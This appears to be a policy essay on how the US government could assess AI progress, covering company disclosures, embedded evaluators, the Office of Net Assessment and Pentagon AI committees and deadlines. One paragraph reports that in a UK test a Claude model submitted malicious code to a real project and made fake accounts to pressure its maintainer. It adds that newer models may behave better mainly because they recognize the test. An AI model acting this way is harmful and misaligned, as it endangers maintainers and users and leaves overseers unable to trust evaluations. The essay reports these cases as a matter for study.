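Company reports fill part of the gap. Only Anthropic, for example, could have estimated how much of its own research Claude was leading. But companies have an interest in how close to AGI they seem. A company gains by seeming close when it is raising money or, as in RAND's Two Moonshots game, asking for government support, but it may gain by seeming further away when legislators are considering limits on AI. An assessor therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that companies always overstate their progress.

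Some claims deserve more trust because a company could be punished for making them falsely. Anthropic, for example, said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically faster progress, and misleading investors is illegal. But lawyers like to list every conceivable risk in filings, so the word "may" there is weak evidence. An admission that hurts the company is better evidence, as it was with the Soviet officers.

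### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check some of what companies report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

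The comparison with banks is generous to Anthropic because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's permission. The redactions can also matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October report on Anthropic.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

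These arrangements cover two companies, but not Google or xAI, which both supply the Pentagon. The evaluators are also mainly interested in safety and the pace of research, so they will not report how American AI compares with China's or what an army could do with it.

A government office could overcome one of these limits if a company let officials with security clearances read material that the company refuses to publish. That might prevent a mistake like RAND's overestimate of Soviet bombers in the 1950s. But an office that depended on a company's goodwill for its best evidence would find it awkward to publish an unwelcome conclusion about that company.

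### Government tests and Chinese companies

Governments also test models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and judged DeepSeek's to be behind on performance, cost and security. This was closer to a net assessment than most AI testing is, because it analyzed two rivals together. But it covered only released models, and comparing models cannot show which country's armed forces would use them better.

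A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an internet connection and without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but also more often said that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they recognized the test, so it is unclear whether the improvement is real.

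The Pentagon has less testing capacity of its own than it used to. Its office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons are ready for use, lost much of its staff in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

Chinese models with open weights are in one respect easier to study than American ones, because analysts can download them, run them on their own computers and examine them closely. But Congress has banned the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China and several other countries, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. The secretary can grant waivers for research and evaluation, one case at a time. The ban makes sense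 for security, but an assessor who needs a new waiver for each important Chinese model will be slow to test these models.

Intelligence agencies have to fill the gaps in public evidence. Satellites can find a large data center, and its power supply gives some idea of how many chips it holds, but satellites can't show which algorithms it runs. This is a serious limitation. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in AI, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude had usually been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes a good deal about itself, they will probably make larger errors about a Chinese company that has reasons to hide its work.

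### ONA since 2025

Somebody in government would have to combine all this evidence, and ONA was the obvious candidate until March 13, 2025, when Hegseth ordered it closed. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his memo ordered the Pentagon to move civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, return military staff to their services, and end the office's research contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office to suit Hegseth's priorities.

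The Pentagon said the closure would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and improve accountability and efficiency. Five weeks earlier, Senator Grassley had asked Hegseth in a letter whether the office was still necessary, and had complained of financial waste. The Independent reports a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year.

RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, argued that ONA's closure was at least partly political, and pointed to a Pentagon social media post the next day that accused the office of taking part in a "Russian collusion hoax". Krepinevich, who had made his name at ONA and was hardly neutral, defended it in an article published by CNAS. He called for an urgent review of the decision and feared that ONA would no longer be an autonomous center for strategic thinking.

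The complaint about waste had some basis, since auditors had found millions of dollars in improperly approved invoices. Those findings were a reason to fix the contracting, but closing the office also ended its work. The New York Times (2025) noted that ONA often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do, and that this research sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results. Such an office is likely to look inefficient to somebody searching for savings.

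The Washington Post reported in *Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment* (October 2025) that Hegseth had brought ONA back in a reduced form, and its budget is now smaller. Yet the official list of senior posts that the Department of Defense (2026) issued in June still has both the office and its director under "Former and Disestablished Positions", with no successor. Both accounts can be true if the new head no longer ranks as a principal adviser to the secretary, because the list covers only senior posts. Losing that rank would matter more than the smaller budget, because much of Marshall's influence came from his right to send findings directly to the secretary.

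### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has given part of the job to somebody else. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a part of the annual defense act, it ordered the secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must:

- forecast how AI may develop toward AGI over several time horizons;
- assess how rivals may use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI;
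- analyze how advanced AI would affect American commanders, training and doctrine;
- write a policy and a strategy for adopting such systems, including ways for people to override them;
- develop options for defending against an enemy's AI.

The first two duties come close to a net assessment, but the last two require the committee to choose policies, which ONA was supposed to leave to others.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and most of the other members are the services' second-ranking officers and the Pentagon's undersecretaries. They can carry out their decisions, which ONA could never do. But they also run the organizations that would lose money or missions if the committee concluded that AI had made some existing force less useful. For example, the admirals who disliked the Arsenal Ship would have been well represented on such a committee.

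The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, ten months after the deadline for setting the committee up. Krepinevich spent 11 months on the 1992 assessment, but it was his main task, and the committee's members have other demanding jobs. Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget and required only one meeting every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before reporting. They worry that members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave out the difficult disagreements.

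The committee may not have met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days in a March letter, which his office released as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

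The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. If it contains forecasts with dates, outsiders will be able to score them, which they can do for only one of ONA's net assessments.

### The AI office and its staff

The Pentagon's main AI office could also do the assessment. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would make that office responsible for preparing the department for AGI. But the office's job, according to the official release that Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, is to put AI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". Its staff must persuade the services to adopt those tools, so they are poorly placed to judge how much difference the tools make.

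The Chief Digital and AI Office has also become harder to follow. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent reports that its new website names only two of its leaders, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. The new name for AI is likely to cause misunderstanding, because researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass people. A reader of a Pentagon paper on "super intelligence" may not know whether it concerns such a system or an ordinary chatbot. ONA, by contrast, changed "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs" to clear up a misunderstanding.

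A small division of the office is responsible for checking that the Pentagon uses AI safely and effectively. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarizes a GAO report on it published on October 14. The division had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

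These employees are among the people who would find out whether American systems work, which a net assessment has to cover, though they do not assess foreign rivals. The shortage may reflect the department's priorities as much as its hiring problems. Hegseth's January strategy ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some uses, but no one can know which risk is larger until someone measures both.

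### The White House accord and the calendar for 2027

The Trump administration has also asked the companies to arrange more checks on themselves. On September 29, 2026, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

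Audits could give a defense office evidence about companies that have no resident evaluators. But each company will hire its own auditor, and a voluntary agreement gives the Pentagon no legal right to read the results. An audit of internal controls can also show that a company follows its safety procedures without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

The accord's next deadlines fall close to those Congress set for the Pentagon. Section 1533 of the same defense act requires a team of Pentagon officials to write a standard method for assessing AI models and then apply it to the department's major systems.

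| Date | What is due | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | White House accord |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls | White House accord |
| January 31, 2027 | Steering committee's report to Congress | Section 1535 |
| June 1, 2027 | Standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Section 1533 |
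| December 31, 2027 | End of the steering committee | Section 1535 |
| January 1, 2028 | Completed assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems | Section 1533 |

If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a given level of AI performance will become nearly 190 times cheaper between the signing of the act in December 2025 and the last of these dates. The assessments will also leave out systems that are still in research or have fewer than 500 users a year, although Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

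The dates also fall in an unhelpful order. The steering committee has to report on AGI four months before the Pentagon must have a standard way to assess the models it already uses, and the committee's mandate ends the day before the first assessments are due.
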